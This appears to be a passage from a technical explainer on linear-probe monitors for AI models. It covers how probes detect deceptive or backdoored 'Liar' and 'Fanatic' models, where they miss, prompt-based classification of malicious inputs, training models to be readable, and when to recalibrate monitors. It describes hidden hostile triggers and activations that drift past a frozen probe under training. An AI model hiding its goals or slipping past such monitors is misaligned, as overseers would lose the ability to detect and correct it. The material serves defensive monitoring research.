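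The probe's direction came from yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model replied.

| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The original model is never hostile, so every flag in the last column is a false alarm. When the probe read any single layer from 18 to 25, it flagged the Liar at least 75% of the time and never flagged the original model. An operator with examples from the Liar would choose one of these layers, but the probe missed the Fanatic every time at all of them.

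In the last four layers, however, the Fanatic's average score was between −0.16 and −1.23, and the original model's was between 0.18 and 0.48, where lower means more deceptive. The probe flagged both models too often, but a lower threshold might have separated them. This would need testing on more prompts, because the detection rates come in steps of 25%, which suggests there were about four test prompts.

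In another test, Haralambiev ran the probe on the Fanatic's activations after it had written its justification. The Fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where deceptive training examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. Haralambiev interprets this as belief without internal conflict. But a score this extreme may only mean that the activation is unlike any training example, and an operator could flag extreme scores in both directions. When Haralambiev replaced the justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it.

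These probes learned to predict a label for self-reported danger and dishonesty, so their failure doesn't show that hostility is unreadable. A probe trained on hostile and helpful replies would test that. Haralambiev also proves that no efficient method can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger looks random to anyone without a secret key. The proof treats the model as a black box, and its extension to the model's internals is a conjecture. A model has to compute whether a trigger is present in order to act on it, and when the model writes the hostile answer, its output layer can read the result.

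### Asking the model to classify the prompt

An operator can also make a concept easier to read. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the last token of this instruction. The system then discards the added tokens and answers the original message, so the response to the user is unaffected. The instruction is 29 tokens long and the system can reuse the model's processing of the prompt, so the method adds little computation.

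The same instruction follows every prompt, so it adds no information about harm. Like the added question that Cunningham and colleagues used, it provides a fixed position where the model can combine information from the prompt, and it makes it useful for the model to compute a classification there. To separate these effects, David and Fomin compared several instructions on attacks from sources that were not in the probe's training data. The table gives changes in percentage points compared with no instruction. Detection is measured at a 1% false-alarm rate.

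| Added instruction | Llama: AUROC | Llama: detection | Gemma: AUROC | Gemma: detection | Qwen: AUROC | Qwen: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | −9.1 | +0.6 | +17.3 | +0.8 | +4.7 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | −8.4 | +2.7 | +17.6 | +1.2 | +4.2 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +19.6 | +3.2 | +24.2 | +0.6 | +4.5 |

Asking the model for a classification affected AUROC more than naming the classes did. This is puzzling, since "A or B" doesn't tell the model what to look for. David and Fomin don't identify the mechanism. At low false-alarm rates, naming the real classes clearly improved detection on Llama and Gemma, but only slightly on Qwen, whose probes already ranked prompts well.

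On Gemma, the classification instruction also made different attacks look more alike. The directions from harmless prompts to each source's attacks had an average cosine with one another of 0.18 without the instruction and 0.90 with it. With the instruction, a direction built from the other sources separated a new source with an AUROC of about 0.93 instead of 0.74. Adding any text, even an irrelevant fact, raised this AUROC by nearly the same amount, so much of the improvement probably came from the fixed reading position. Naming the classes raised AUROC by almost the same amount at layers 40 and 47.

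### Training a model to be readable

Developers can go further and train readability into the model. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, attaches linear classifiers to a layer during training and adds their loss to the usual one:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w · classifier loss

The weight w sets how much the model gives up for readability. Because the classifiers and the model adapt to each other, Dingeto measures success with new probes trained afterwards.

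In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the method raised the AUROC for detecting 64 chosen words in the recent text from 0.77–0.80 to 0.97–0.99. The language-modelling loss rose by about 0.01 nats, within the noise. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. The first attempt with 512 words failed because the classifiers lowered their loss by always predicting "absent", and only the new probes revealed this. Words outside the chosen set became no easier to detect. Dingeto did not try the method on a concept such as deception, which is much harder to label than the presence of a word.

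The effect also faded when Dingeto removed the classifiers and continued ordinary training. AUROC for the chosen words fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps and to 0.80 after 2,000. Applying the classifier loss at every tenth step kept AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90. Newly trained probes also did worse, so realigning an old probe would not have been enough to restore performance.

Training against a monitor can make a concept less readable without removing the information. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), activations shifted past the boundary of a frozen probe, while continually updated probes rotated by up to about 90°.

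### When to choose the layer again

An operator can find out what has changed by keeping a set of harmless prompts and a labelled set with several types of harm, and scoring both after every update.

| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The false-alarm rate changes but AUROC holds | The scores have shifted | Set the threshold again |
| AUROC falls, and a new probe at the same layer restores it | The direction has moved | Realign or retrain the probe, then set the threshold |
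| A new probe at the same layer falls short, but one at another layer does not | The concept is now easier to read elsewhere | Choose the layer again |
| New probes fall short at every layer | The labels are outdated, the data contain less evidence, or the concept has a form the probe can't read | Check the labels and the data, then try other token positions or a stronger probe |

The operator should repeat the whole procedure after fine-tuning, but a quick check of scores is usually enough after quantisation. If the labels describe the model's behaviour, the operator has to collect them again before running any of these tests. A new type of harm needs its own layerwise curve even if the model hasn't changed, because an average over all types could hide a layer where the monitor misses one of them completely.
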